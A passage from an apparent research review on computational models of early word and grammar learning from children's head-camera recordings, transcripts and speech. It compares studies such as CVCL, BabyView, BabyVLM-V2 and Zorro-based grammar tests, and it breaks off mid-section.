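Before she knows a word, a child needs some way to recognise moments that are useful for learning it, and the speaker's attention is an obvious clue. Baldwin's experiment suggests that toddlers already use it. A toddler who checks her father's gaze or pointing finger could ignore many of the false pairings that Yu and colleagues recorded, or correct them by looking where he is looking. Frank and colleagues cite studies in which toddlers who were more sensitive to such cues tended to learn words faster, as did children whose parents' talk was more aligned. These are correlations, and a child who learns words easily may also be more attentive to people.

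Lin and colleagues list gaze, pointing and joint attention, in which two people knowingly attend to the same thing, among the cues that future models should use. They haven't tested any of these cues. A model would need to find the parent's face or hand in the picture and work out where it was directed. Often neither is in the frame, though BabyView's tall picture should help. Without a record of the child's gaze, a model might still identify what the parent was attending to but not whether the child was attending to it too.

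Timing may also matter. A father may ask about a shoe that comes into view a few seconds later, too late for a model that pairs his words with a single frame. Frank and colleagues tried letting the model choose the best match from 11 frames, covering five seconds on either side of the utterance. This helped somewhat, mostly with the off-the-shelf encoders, probably because a longer window also brings in more irrelevant frames, and a model with a weak vision encoder is less able to choose among them.

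A longer window could also connect one remark with the next. "Look at that!" signals that the speaker is talking about something visible, without naming it. If the next remark is "It's a giraffe", a learner that treats the two as one exchange has good reason to link "giraffe" to something in view. Tan and colleagues suggest analysing such exchanges as a whole, including who first drew attention to the object.

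A more ambitious approach is to build a model that infers what the speaker is talking about. The model would treat the topic of each utterance as unknown and possibly out of view, and look for word meanings and topics that together explain what people said. Suppose it already has some evidence that "ball" means a ball. When someone says "ball" with no ball in sight, it can infer that the topic is absent and leave the word's meaning unchanged. A contrastive model would instead associate the word more strongly with whatever was in the frame. Some older simulations did infer topics, but from scenes that people had already turned into lists of objects.

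Frank and colleagues hope for a model that finds the useful utterances as it learns. It could start with a few words learned from ordinary counting, use them to recognise when people are talking about the scene, and give those moments more weight when learning other words. But early mistakes could skew which utterances it selects. A model that had linked "hand" to sand would treat every use of the word in a sandpit as a good example, and might never give enough weight to the bath-time remark that could correct it. A parent's pointing would help because it is evidence that doesn't depend on the words the model has already learned.

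## Whether the results hold for other children, data and tests

CVCL's score of 61.6% came from one child's recordings, hand-made transcripts, one network design and one set of test frames. Two of its developers, Wai Keen Vong and Brenden Lake, varied all of these in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025). Two other groups (Frank and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues) have since trained similar models on BabyView, and their results look contradictory.

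### Other transcripts and videos of the same child

Only Sam's recordings had enough hand-made transcripts to train on, so Vong and Lake needed automatic ones to study Alice and Asa. To test these, they trained a model on WhisperX transcripts of the videos CVCL had learned from. The model scored 56.9% on the original 22-category test, compared with CVCL's 61.6%.

The transcripts may not account for the whole difference, because the new model also used a vision transformer as its vision encoder, instead of CVCL's convolutional network. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns how much each patch should influence the interpretation of the others. The new model also made at most 100 passes through the data, instead of 400. Vong and Lake didn't train it on the hand-made transcripts, which would have separated the effect of the transcripts from the effects of the other changes.

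The transcript errors didn't prevent learning, though, and Vong and Lake suggest two reasons. The test covers only common nouns, which people said often enough that some mistakes didn't matter. What a child sees also changes slowly, so an utterance with a slightly wrong start time is still usually paired with a frame of the same scene. Frank and colleagues' experiment with a wider time window fits this, since the extra frames didn't change the overall pattern of results.

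To check that such models don't just memorise scenes, Vong and Lake trained one only on other videos of Sam. It scored 57.1%, almost the same as the model trained on the original videos. But the new model had about 92,000 training utterances instead of 40,000, and the extra data may have made up for some loss. The new videos also show the same home and many of the same objects, so the result doesn't show how well the model would do in another home.

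With all of Sam's videos, about 3.5 times as much data as CVCL had, the score rose only to 63.2%. Vong and Lake suggest that the added videos mostly contain more of the same scenes and remarks, or that some of the test categories are hard for any model, since even CLIP scored only 66.7%. The difficulty of the frames can't be the whole explanation, because a classifier that Vong and colleagues had trained on labelled frames from Sam's videos scored about 15 points higher than CLIP. That classifier may partly have learned how the labellers dealt with ambiguous frames, though.

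### Alice and Asa

To compare the three children, Vong and Lake needed a test of things that all three saw and heard about. They took words from the CDI that were highly concrete and occurred in all three sets of transcripts, which left 156 candidates. They used CLIP to search the videos for frames that matched each word, then checked every frame it found. They kept the 41 categories with at least ten good frames from each child, including "banana", "sock", "knee" and "porch". They then tested each child's model on frames from that child's videos, in four-way choices with 100 trials per category.

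| Child | Training utterances | Best accuracy on 41 categories | Validation utterances that CLIP matched to a frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | 122,571 | 51% | 13.5% |
| Asa | 71,101 | 49% | 10.0% |
| Alice | 72,810 | 43% | 9.9% |

All three models did better than the 25% expected from guessing, so CVCL's success wasn't limited to Sam. If the models guessed whenever they couldn't identify a picture, Sam's and Asa's models identified about a third of the pictures without guessing, and Alice's about a quarter. These scores are lower than those on the original 22 categories, perhaps because the new test includes rarer words and some that are hard to tell apart in a picture, such as "bed" and "bedroom" or "leg" and "knee". Sam's model may have had a small advantage, because some of its test frames came from videos used in training.

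Alice's model scored lower even though it had slightly more data than Asa's. After watching a number of the videos, Vong and Lake suspected that her parents' conversations were the reason. Her parents often talked to each other about something the camera didn't show, so the words matched the picture less often. Children can learn words from overheard talk, but Vong and Lake note that in experiments the new word often had to be relevant to what the child could see.

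Their data only partly support this explanation. They had used CLIP to pick out well-matched utterances from the validation recordings, which are set aside to monitor a model's progress during training. A larger share of utterances passed this filter for Sam than for Alice (last column of the table), as the explanation predicts. But the share for Asa was almost the same as for Alice, and Asa's model still scored six points higher than Alice's. The validation recordings cover only a few dozen videos per child, so they may not be typical. Alice's test frames may also have been harder, since each child's test used different pictures.

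Frank and colleagues tested whether a model learns more from many children's recordings than from one child's. They trained models on 30,000, 100,000 or 300,000 pairs of frames and utterances and varied how many BabyView children the pairs came from. For a given number of pairs, those from one child or a few were about as useful as those from many. This is reassuring for studies of single children, because it suggests that a model trained on one home isn't at a great disadvantage when tested on photographs of unfamiliar objects.

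However, they ran this comparison only with their best off-the-shelf encoder. That encoder had already learned from internet images how much cups can vary, so it depended less on seeing cups in many homes. An encoder trained only on children's video might benefit more from variety. The largest comparison also can't have included a model trained on a single child's data. The child with the most footage contributed 192 hours, or about 134,000 utterances at BabyView's average rate of talk, well short of the 300,000 needed.

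### Other language encoders

Vong and Lake tried three ways of turning an utterance into an embedding. The simplest was close to CVCL's average of word embeddings, but they added a second learned embedding to each word to mark its position in the utterance. For an utterance of $n$ words with word embeddings $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and position embeddings $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the result is

$$u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(w_k + p_k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k$$

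The last term is the same for every utterance of $n$ words, so it adds only information about the utterance's length, and the embedding still ignores word order.

The second encoder was a small transformer, which can take word order into account and give "ball" more weight than "the". The third was the same transformer with an additional task, predicting each next word of the utterance. Its training objective combined the two tasks:

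$$L_{\text{joint}} = L_{\text{next word}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{contrastive}}$$

The transformers did about as well as the simple average or slightly worse, and no encoder was best across all the sets of recordings. This is expected because the test gives the model a single word, so it doesn't measure how well an encoder handles sentences. Vong and Lake conclude that the data matter more than the model's design. This holds for the language encoders they tried, but all their models had the same kind of vision encoder and the same contrastive objective. When Frank and colleagues changed the vision encoder, the effect was much larger than any difference between these language encoders.

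### Why two studies of BabyView seem to disagree

Lin and colleagues reported that their contrastive model trained on BabyView got 52.0% of the nouns right when choosing between two pictures. Frank and colleagues' best model got 81.6% right when choosing among four. To compare these scores, suppose a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. If its accuracy is $a$ and there are $n$ pictures, the share of answers it knows is

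$$k = \frac{a - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

This gives 4% for Lin and colleagues' model and 75% for Frank and colleagues'. Allowing for the number of pictures widens the gap, so other differences between the studies must explain it.

| | Lin and colleagues | Frank and colleagues, best model |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 863 hours | 2,441 hours |
| Training pairs | 468,000 | 1,686,105 |
| Vision encoder | Trained on about 4 million BabyView frames | Trained on about 1.7 billion internet images |
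| Test words | Nouns from very rare to very common | 60 common objects |
| Test pictures | Generated images, in photographic and cartoon styles | Photographs on a white background |
| Wrong pictures | One, from the same broad category | Three, from random categories |
| Accuracy | 52.0% | 81.6% |
| Share of answers known | 4% | 75% |

The vision encoder is probably the most important difference, since Frank and colleagues' models did far worse on the same test when their encoders were trained only on BabyView. Those scores were in line with Vong and Lake's. The remaining disagreement is that models with BabyView encoders did clearly better than chance in one study but barely better in the other.

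Lin and colleagues had less than a third as many training pairs, which must explain some of this, since accuracy rose with more data in Frank and colleagues' experiments. But Vong and Lake's model for Asa did clearly better than chance with only 71,000 utterances, so too little data can't be the main reason for the 52.0% score.

The results depend heavily on the test. When the three wrong pictures come from random categories, a model can often choose the dog even if it has learned only that "dog" means some kind of animal. Lin and colleagues' test rules this out, so it measures only the finer distinctions that encoders trained on children's video seem to make poorly. Its words are also harder, because the researchers sampled across all frequencies, from words that occur once in the training data to those that occur more than 512 times.

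How successful a model appears depends heavily on the test. Lin and colleagues also ran several models on DevBench, an older set of tests based on experiments with people. In its test with two pictures, their BabyView model scored 57.0% and CVCL 59.2%. In a vocabulary test with four pictures, their model scored 30.0% and CVCL 27.7%. CVCL, the best-known success in this field, therefore did about as well as an apparent failure when both were given the same questions. The two-picture test has only 75 trials, and 21% of the words in the four-picture test never occur in the BabyView data, so small differences mean little. CLIP scored over 95% on both tests, so the pictures are clear enough.

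Lin and colleagues' model also did poorly on DevBench, so the unusual generated images in their own test can't be the main problem either. A model of the same design got 77.5% of the nouns right on their test after training on captioned photographs, so the test isn't impossible for this design.

Even Frank and colleagues' best model did much worse on a harder test. They gave it a vocabulary test designed for children aged 5 to 12, which has 159 items with four pictures each. It scored 48%. By the formula above, it answered about 31% of the items correctly without guessing, compared with 75% for the common objects. Some of the words never occurred in its training data, but 142 of the 159 occurred in the BabyView transcripts.

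These results are compatible. Models whose vision is trained on children's recordings learn something about common words, but the tests so far give little sign that they can tell a dog from a cat. Frank and colleagues didn't run their best model on Lin and colleagues' test. Doing so would show how much of the gap better vision can close.

### A model that practised for its tests

All the models so far in this section choose a picture by comparing embeddings. In *BabyVLM-V2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), mostly at Boston University, describe a generative model that answers questions in words. They trained its vision encoder, which has 300 million adjustable values, and its language model, which has 1.1 billion, from scratch on SAYCam. They tested the model on ten tasks adapted from the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of standard assessments for children up to 42 months old. Most of the pictures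 in these tasks came from SAYCam.

The model averaged 63.9% across the tasks in their main comparison, while guessing would give 31.8%. It beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on some of them. But its scores varied widely between tasks, as this selection shows.

| Task | Guessing | Model trained on SAYCam | GPT-4o | Practice examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say which of two artificial pictures has more objects | 50.0% | 99.7% | 87.9% | 11,200 |
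| Match a picture to its copy, not its mirror image | 33.3% | 96.4% | 89.8% | 12,300 |
| Count up to 12 objects | 8.3% | 47.3% | 39.0% | 13,700 |
| Say which corner of a frame contains a named object | 25.0% | 37.8% | 81.7% | 12,300 |
| Choose the picture that matches a word | 25.0% | 32.4% | 93.7% | 22,400 |

The model did best on tasks that require almost no knowledge of words, such as finding a picture's exact copy. When it had to match a word with a picture, it did only slightly better than chance, even after training on 22,400 examples of that task. The test covers hundreds of words, and the wrong pictures are usually related to the word in meaning or sound. This makes it much harder than CVCL's test, although both use frames from the same collection.

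The practice examples are part of what Wang and colleagues call instruction tuning, a last stage of training in which the model sees 113,000 questions with their correct answers. They left two tasks out of this stage to see whether the model's skills would transfer to them, and it scored close to chance on both. In one, the model had to choose which of two pictures matched a word. According to the supplement to *BabyVLM-V2*, the items came directly from the four-picture vocabulary test, but the model had learned so few words that there was little to transfer. The other failure is more revealing because the model had learned to count objects to some extent, yet it couldn't name the number of items in a small group when the question came in a new form.

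The 478 hours of raw recordings count as child-scale data, but the data used to train the filter does not. Wang and colleagues used models related to CLIP to discard speech that didn't match the video, which left 138 hours of clips. A child has no such filter, and those models had learned from huge numbers of captioned images and videos.

The 113,000 practice questions are further from a child's experience. Most of the pictures come from the children's cameras, but GPT-4o labelled the objects, another program located them, and people checked some of the results. Parents do quiz toddlers, asking "Where's the cat?" over a picture book and correcting the answer, but to match this training a child would need about 13 such questions in every waking hour from 6 to 32 months of age, many of them about mirror images. The number of pictures may be realistic for a child, but this kind of questioning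 is not. The overall score of 63.9% therefore shows what a small model can do with a child's recordings and a great deal of added training, so it can't be used to judge what is learnable from the recordings alone.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the transcripts with captions that GPT-4o had written for the videos, then gave the model the same practice questions. The overall score rose only from 63.9% to 65.4%, and the vocabulary score from 32.4% to 34.3%. They conclude that the original speech already provided strong supervision. It is equally plausible that neither kind of text mattered much because the model learned most of what it needed from the practice questions. Testing the model before that last stage of training would help to decide between these explanations.

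An earlier version of the project, *BabyVLM* (Wang, Chandra and colleagues, 2025), moved even further from recordings by converting existing datasets into a simpler, child-directed form. Models trained on the converted data beat models trained only on SAYCam. This helps people who want to train small models cheaply, but the training data no longer come from a child's life.

Wang and colleagues also rebuilt their later tests with video from adults' head cameras. On these tests, the SAYCam model scored 41.1%, above the 31.8% expected from guessing but well below its results on children's video. Adults see from higher up, and objects fill much less of the frame in their recordings. The adult footage also comes from 923 people, while the SAYCam footage comes from three children in four homes.

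### What these families can represent

Data from a single child is enough to show that a certain kind of learning is possible. Data from three children makes it unlikely that the result depends on some oddity of Sam's home, but it can't show how often such learning would succeed. If models like these failed for half of all children, the models for three children picked at random would still all succeed one time in eight. These three children also weren't picked at random, since all had psychologists as mothers.

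Three scores are also too few to show why results differ between children. Alice's recordings differ from Asa's in how her parents talked and in many other ways, any of which could account for the six-point difference in scores.

BabyView has many more children, but Frank and colleagues note that the project aimed to collect as much video as possible, not to represent a population. The homes were mostly well-off and may have had much the same cups, shoes and picture books, which limits what comparing one child with many can show. A household where several generations live together, or where adults seldom address babies directly, could have a very different ratio of useful to irrelevant talk, and judging by Alice's result, this could matter.

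The tests also limit how widely the results apply. Vong and Lake could include only objects that appeared in all three homes, and Frank and colleagues tested common objects in English. Such tests leave out anything particular to one family, which may be where children's vocabularies differ most.

Researchers would need to train a separate model for each of many children to find out how much the outcome depends on the home. At BabyView's average rate of talk, 100,000 utterances require about 143 hours of recording, but the average child in Frank and colleagues' data contributed 51 hours.

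## What models learn about grammar and meaning from speech to children

The word-learning models covered so far mostly ignore word order, and most of their tests use single words. To find out what a learner can pick up about grammar, researchers train language models on transcripts of speech to children, usually without pictures.

### Training on transcripts and testing with minimal pairs

Given the words so far, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Training adjusts the model so that the word somebody actually said gets a higher probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole sentence of $n$ words:

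$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}P(w_k\mid w_1,\dots,w_{k-1})$$

Researchers test grammar with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "I saw this toy" and "I saw this toys". The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The two sentences have to be nearly identical because a sentence's probability also depends on what it means and how common its words are. A widely used set called Zorro has 23 such tests, built from words common in speech to children.

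### Grammar from one child's transcripts

Three of the four researchers behind CVCL had previously worked with Sam's transcripts as text. In *Finding Structure in One Child's Linguistic Experience*, Wang, Vong and colleagues (2023) trained models on the transcripts with Sam's own speech removed. One model was an LSTM that predicted the next word, and a simpler one predicted a missing word from the words on either side of it.

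The models learned similar embeddings for words that people use in similar ways, without any labels for parts of speech. The embeddings of nouns separated from those of verbs, and verbs that take an object, such as "want", separated from verbs that don't. The nouns also formed groups such as animals, clothing and body parts. "Milk", "farm" and "cow" ended up close together because Sam's parents had read him a picture book about a farm.

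Wang and colleagues tested whether the models used this knowledge by blanking out a noun or verb at 2,412 places in utterances kept out of training, as in "we are going to ___ here". The LSTM favoured the correct category 98% of the time, compared with 65% for always choosing verbs.

Agreement between words was harder. The LSTM got 67.7% of pairs like "this toy" and "this toys" right, but only 55.7% of pairs that tested whether a verb matched its subject. The models did well on some other tests, such as those on pronoun forms, but so did a program that only counted pairs of neighbouring words. Wang and colleagues note that English-speaking children start to produce subject-verb agreement reliably between about 26 and 46 months. Sam's transcripts stop at 25 months, so Sam may not have been producing it reliably by then either.

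In *A systematic investigation of learnability from single child linguistic input*, Qin, Wang and Lake (2024) repeated the work with six networks and CHILDES transcripts of two more children, Sarah and Ellie. The researchers also trained networks on a similar amount of Wikipedia text and on a much larger part of CHILDES that combines transcripts of many children.

| Training text | Tokens | Zorro accuracy across the six networks |
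|---|---|---|
| Sam | 212,000 | 65–70% |
| Sarah | 221,000 | 66–70% |
| Ellie | 240,000 | 64–66% |
| Wikipedia | 261,000 | 57–62% |
| CHILDES, many children | 8.2 million | 78–88% |

The choice of network made little difference when the training data came from a single child, much as Vong and Lake later found for word learning. All of these networks could predict from context whether a missing word was a noun or a verb. They were close to chance on subject-verb agreement when a relative clause separated the subject from the verb, as in "the dogs that chased the cat are tired".

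Models trained on speech to children scored higher on the Zorro test than models trained on Wikipedia, partly because of what the test contains. One item pairs "give her the purple bear" with the ungrammatical "the purple bear gave her". No sentence in the Wikipedia sample began with "give", so the models trained on it assigned the correct sentence a very low probability. Such an item measures familiarity with commands as well as knowledge of grammar.

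The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) rates the evidence from Wang and colleagues as "moderately positive". That seems fair, since a general-purpose network can learn the main word classes and some local patterns from a few hundred thousand words, but mostly fails to learn patterns that span more of the sentence.

### Twenty families compared

Sam's, Sarah's and Ellie's transcripts come from different projects, so it is hard to say why one child's transcripts are better training data than another's. Feng and colleagues instead used BabyView transcripts from 20 families who spoke only English. Each family contributed between about 1,000 and 725,000 tokens, for a total of 2.8 million.

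Feng and colleagues trained two kinds of model, each in two sizes. GPT-2 predicts the next word, while GPT-BERT, which had done well in the BabyLM competition, also learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. They trained each model on each family's data separately, on mixtures of families and on all the data together, with five runs per dataset from different random starting values.

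| Model (adjustable values) | Zorro, average single family | Zorro, largest single family | Zorro, all 20 families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 55.2% | 58.1% | 67.1% |
| GPT-2 (39 million) | 55.9% | 57.5% | 62.7% |
| GPT-BERT (119 million) | 57.8% | 59.1% | 67.0% |
| GPT-BERT (30 million) | 56.9% | 54.4% | 63.6% |

The larger GPT-2's rise from 55% to 67% comes mainly from more text, not from a greater variety of families. The full set has 20 times as many tokens as the average family's data. When Feng and colleagues combined data from different families but kept the total near 730,000 tokens, the same model scored 59.6% with two families and 56.6% with twenty. Frank and colleagues likewise found that the number of children mattered little for word learning when the amount of data was equal.

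Oddly, the largest family's 725,000 tokens gave a lower score than Sam's 212,000 did in the study by Qin and colleagues. The BabyView transcripts were generated automatically and include the child's own speech, and the BabyView models were larger. The two groups also filtered Zorro differently to suit their vocabularies. Any of these differences could affect the scores, so it's safer to compare scores within each study than between them.

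The models learned much less about meaning. Feng and colleagues compared the models' measure of how similar two words are with people's ratings, and the correlation for the larger GPT-2 rose from 0.05 for the average family to 0.15 for all families. In another test, a model has to apply what it has learned about a category to an unfamiliar member, for instance by assigning "a wug can bark" a higher probability after a statement that a wug is a dog. Every model scored within about a point of chance on this test and on a test of everyday world knowledge, which involves telling plausible continuations from implausible ones.

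Feng and colleagues suggest that talk at home may contain too little information about the wider world, and that children may get the rest from books and outings. The models may also have had too little text. When Feng and colleagues trained the same models on 10 to 200 million words of simple dialogue written by GPT-4, scores on all four tests rose steadily each time the amount of data was multiplied. Scores mostly rose at different rates for the real and artificial text, and they suggest that the artificial dialogues are richer. But the smallest artificial set was more than three times the size of the largest real one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of text from the effect of the amount.

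### What made some transcripts better

Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families had scores that differed by several points. To find out why, Feng and colleagues measured 175 features of their 25 training sets and used three statistical methods to look for features that predicted better models. The predictor that came up most often was how much one word helps predict the next. Others were the variety in the order of word classes, how far the language differed from that of other families, and the amount of speech from both caregivers and children.

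They see a parallel with research on children, which links vocabulary growth to the quality of speech as well as its quantity. The evidence is only suggestive. With 175 features and 25 datasets, some features will predict the scores by chance, and five of the datasets reuse text from the other 20. Several of the top predictors, such as the number of words the child said, also largely measure how much text there was. Even the most frequent predictor ranked in the top ten in only nine of 36 analyses.

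Feng and colleagues then asked whether the models could help predict when children learn particular words. From the CDI checklists that BabyView parents filled in, they estimated the age at which half of children would say each word. They compared predictions of that age based on how often people said the word with predictions based on how well the models predicted it in context. Both also took into account the word's part of speech and how concrete it is.

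How predictable a word was for the models was related to the age at which children learn it, but word frequency always predicted that age at least as well. This held for models trained on single families, on all 20 families together and on 24.5 million words of CHILDES. The result therefore gives no evidence that the models capture anything about the order in which children learn words beyond what frequency explains.

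### Whether seeing helps with language

A child who hears "do you want a banana" is usually looking at something, and that might make the words easier to learn. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving their LSTM a frame from Sam's camera along with each utterance. They measured the effect with perplexity, which is calculated from the probabilities $p_i$ that a model gives to each of the $n$ words people actually said:

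$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 25 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely words. The frames reduced perplexity from 24.8 to 22.1, with the largest gains for nouns and verbs. Some of the improvement was indirect, as when "banana" became more predictable with no banana in view, probably because the frame showed a kitchen. The frames hardly changed how the model organised its words.

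In *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023) used captioned photographs from the internet to test whether images help models learn word meanings. They trained some models on the captions alone, some on images paired with whole captions, and some on images paired with the caption's words one at a time. The training text ranged from 100,000 to 50 million tokens.

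With little training data, a contrastive model trained on images paired with single words came closer to people's judgments of how related two words are than a model trained only on text. It was also better at predicting features of a word's meaning, such as that apples are edible. Its advantage was in concrete words. It was worse at identifying parts of speech and relating verbs to one another, as might be expected of a model that learns from still pictures. With 50 million tokens, the text-only model matched or outperformed it. *Language with Vision* (2022) also found that images improved word embeddings trained on small amounts of text.

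Zhuang and colleagues found almost no benefit from giving the models images and whole captions together. The contrastive model did much worse with whole captions than with single words. A generative model related words almost exactly as a text-only model did, so it seems to have learned from the neighbouring words and made little use of the picture.

This helps explain a negative result from Lin and colleagues, whose models also learned from whole utterances. They tested each model's language part on grammar and meaning before and after joint training with images. On BabyView, the contrastive model's language score fell from 72.4% to 71.4% and the generative model's from 58.8% to 54.6%. With well-matched captions, the contrastive model's score barely moved (76.2% to 76.4%) and the generative model's fell from 65.1% to 58.1%, so poor alignment between speech and scene can't fully explain the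 result.

The two studies also used different tests. Zhuang and colleagues found gains in tests of single words but none in tests of sentences, while Lin and colleagues tested mostly grammar and word choice within sentences. A picture of a dog can help a model learn what "dog" means, but it contains little information about whether "dog" needs "this" or "these" before it.

Frank and colleagues looked for the same kind of benefit in a model trained on family talk. They checked whether nouns that people consider related, such as "spoon" and "fork", had similar embeddings in their best word-learning model. The correlation with people's judgments was 0.31. They also trained word2vec, an older method that learns only from which words occur near each other, on the same utterances, and its correlation was 0.45.

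Vision still contributed something beyond word2vec, since the visual model's similarities correlated with people's judgments even after Frank and colleagues statistically controlled for word2vec. The visual model's nouns also grouped by meaning, with nine of ten CDI categories clustering better than chance. These results again came from the encoder trained on internet images, though, and the correlations were much lower when the researchers included words other than nouns.

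People don't need sight to learn what words mean. Zhuang and colleagues cite research showing that adults who were born blind have a rich understanding of visual words. Vision may still speed up the learning of concrete words, but current methods of combining it with language lose much of what a model could learn from either.

### What the grammar scores say about inborn knowledge

The best-known nativist argument about grammar is the linguist Noam Chomsky's "poverty of the stimulus" argument. The sentences a child hears fit countless possible grammars, yet children reliably learn the right one, so Chomsky concluded that inborn knowledge must guide them.

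Questions are the standard example. English speakers turn "the dog that is barking can swim" into a question by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb, "can", to the front: "Can the dog that is barking swim?" A learner who had heard only simple questions might instead move the first auxiliary and say "Is the dog that barking can swim?" Both rules turn "the dog can swim" into "Can the dog swim?", so a learner can't tell from simple sentences which rule is right.

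In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) argue that models trained on realistic amounts of text don't support the claim that language models refute Chomsky. Some researchers had made that claim because the models learn grammar without built-in rules. The paper reviews results from the BabyLM competition and related work. The best entry it considers, trained on 100 million words, scored 86% on BLiMP, a broad set of minimal pairs. Individual people agree with the expected answers nearly 90% of the time.

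Scores were much lower on the constructions that matter most to the argument. After training on 9.6 million words from CHILDES, one network followed the correct rule for questions 26% of the time and another 15%. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) introduced a test of such constructions. GPT-2 scored 65% on it after 10 million words of mostly spoken language and 69% after 50 million, and remained close to chance on questions. Too little text can explain the failures of models trained on one child's transcripts, but it is a less convincing explanation here, because a child in a talkative family hears about 50 million words by the age of five.

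Bazin and colleagues also doubt that the training resembles childhood. The winner of the second BabyLM competition learned from a mixture in which only about a tenth of the text was speech to children, and one winner of the third used none. Like CVCL, the models go through their data several times. Later competitions limited entrants to ten passes, but ten passes through 100 million words still amount to a billion words of training. The organisers have answered that people remember what they heard and can learn from it again, an argument Bazin and colleagues consider unjustified as it stands. Wang and colleagues defend their own repeated passes differently, saying that they ask what is learnable in principle and don't claim to imitate how a child learns.

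The tests are also open to dispute. People can judge a sentence on its own, whereas minimal pairs let a model compare grammatical and ungrammatical versions, which may be easier. Defenders of the method answer that a sentence's probability depends so heavily on its meaning that only comparing nearly identical sentences isolates the effect of grammar.

Bazin and colleagues' most ambitious conclusion is that these models and children work differently. Their main evidence is that speech to children was not consistently better as training text. GPT-2 scored 61% on BLiMP whether it was trained on 4.3 million words of CHILDES or of Wikipedia, although training on mostly spoken text did produce better scores than Wikipedia on the poverty-of-the-stimulus test. But no child has learned language mainly from encyclopedia articles, so there is no human result for the models' scores to contradict. Bazin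 and colleagues also cite evidence that Tsimane children in Bolivia hear little speech directed at them, which suggests that such speech may not be essential for children either.

Bazin and colleagues caution that the failures don't prove that inborn grammar is necessary. A text-only model lacks much of the information a child has. A child who can see which dog is barking may work out what a question means and use that to understand its structure.

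There is also a theoretical reply to Chomsky that doesn't depend on any neural network. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013) reviews proofs that a learner can succeed without anyone correcting its mistakes if it prefers the simplest description of what it hears. Such a learner chooses the grammar $G$ that minimises

$$L(G)+L(D\mid G)$$

where $L(G)$ is the length of the grammar in bits and $L(D\mid G)$ is the length of the sentences $D$ when the grammar is used to encode them.

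For example, English allows "I gave the library a book" but not "I donated the library a book". Adding this restriction makes the grammar longer, but sentences with "donate" can then be encoded more briefly because there are fewer possibilities to distinguish. If the restriction takes 100 bits to state and saves one bit each time the child hears "donate", it makes up for its added length after 100 uses. A child who heard the word 50 times a year could learn the restriction in two years, but a child who heard it once a year would need 100 years.

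*The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* (2010) reports calculations of this kind by Hsu and Chater for constructions that linguists often argue about. They estimated that some could be learned within a few years and others would take longer than a human life. The estimates also matched children's judgments of sentences better than simple frequency did, though only for a handful of constructions. To learn the slowest ones, a child would need some bias or source of information beyond a preference for simplicity.

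## Learning from sound day by day, and how growth compares with children's

Nearly all the models so far learned from written words, and most went through the same data many times in random order. A child hears sound once, in the order the days happen. Some researchers have trained models under conditions closer to a child's, which makes learning harder, and have compared the models' vocabulary growth with children's.

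### What changes when the input is sound

A transcript spells "ball" the same way every time, but the spoken word never sounds exactly the same twice. Räsänen (2026), in *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input*, reviews models that learn from speech and describes the difficulties involved. A mother sounds different from a father, and her voice changes when she is tired or talking to another adult. Neighbouring sounds change one another, and rooms add echoes and noise. Speakers leave no reliable gaps between words. The learner also has to find the phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another, such as the vowels in "bit" and "bat". These vary between languages, so a learner seems to need words to find the phonemes, and vice versa.

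Many recent models get around this by predicting sound. A common design, contrastive predictive coding, turns each hundredth of a second of sound into an embedding, summarises the embeddings so far and uses the summary to predict the next ones. In training, which uses no phoneme or word labels, the model has to tell the real continuation from sounds taken from other moments, much as CVCL has to pick the right utterance for a frame. It can ignore details that don't help with this, such as the hum of a fridge.

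In an experiment Räsänen describes, Lavechin and colleagues trained such a model on 50 to 3,200 hours of English or French audiobooks, to simulate up to three years of listening. To test whether it could tell phonemes apart, they gave it two recordings of a sequence such as "bat" and one of a close neighbour such as "bit". The model passed a trial if its embeddings of the two "bat"s were closer to each other than to "bit", so guessing would score 50%. It scored 75% after 50 hours of speech and 81% after 3,200, and did better in the language it was trained on than in the other, as infants come to do. It did less well with words, and even after 3,200 hours it gave a real word such as "camp" a higher probability than a made-up one such as "pamp" only about 63% of the time.

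Audiobooks are much cleaner than the sound in a home, where speech is typically no more than 10 decibels louder than the background. When Lavechin and colleagues trained the same design on recordings from children's homes, the model's advantage in its own language disappeared. They recovered some of it by adding mechanisms to separate speech from other sounds and tell speakers apart, and by artificially varying the recordings. These additions are inductive biases, though they concern hearing in general more than language.

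Other models match spoken sentences directly with pictures. They tend to learn phonemes first, then the sound of whole words, then which words go with which objects, even when they are trained only to match speech with pictures. So although infants master the sounds of their language before most words, they don't necessarily work on sounds first. Räsänen and Khorrami also trained a model on a more realistic amount of naming, with 80 common objects mentioned about as many times as parents mention them in two to six months. The model learned some of the words, but only if it was first trained on speech without pictures. The speech still consisted of photograph captions, which match what is in view far better than talk at home does.

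### An agent that listens day by day

The most ambitious attempt to learn from the sound around a single child uses the First 1,000 Days recordings from eight homes, which contain roughly 1,900 to 6,600 hours of speech near each child. Raviv and colleagues described the study in a preprint in March 2026, and *Science* later published it. They call their model a learning agent, although it only listens and can't act. They trained a separate agent on each child's recordings, starting from random values.

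The agent's encoder divides speech into steps of 20 milliseconds and assigns each step to one of 512 sound units. It learns these units with a method related to DINO, in which a student network receives speech with most of its features hidden and predicts the units that a teacher network assigns to the missing parts. At first the units don't correspond to anything in particular. A phoneme usually lasts several steps, so the units can capture finer differences than phonemes do.

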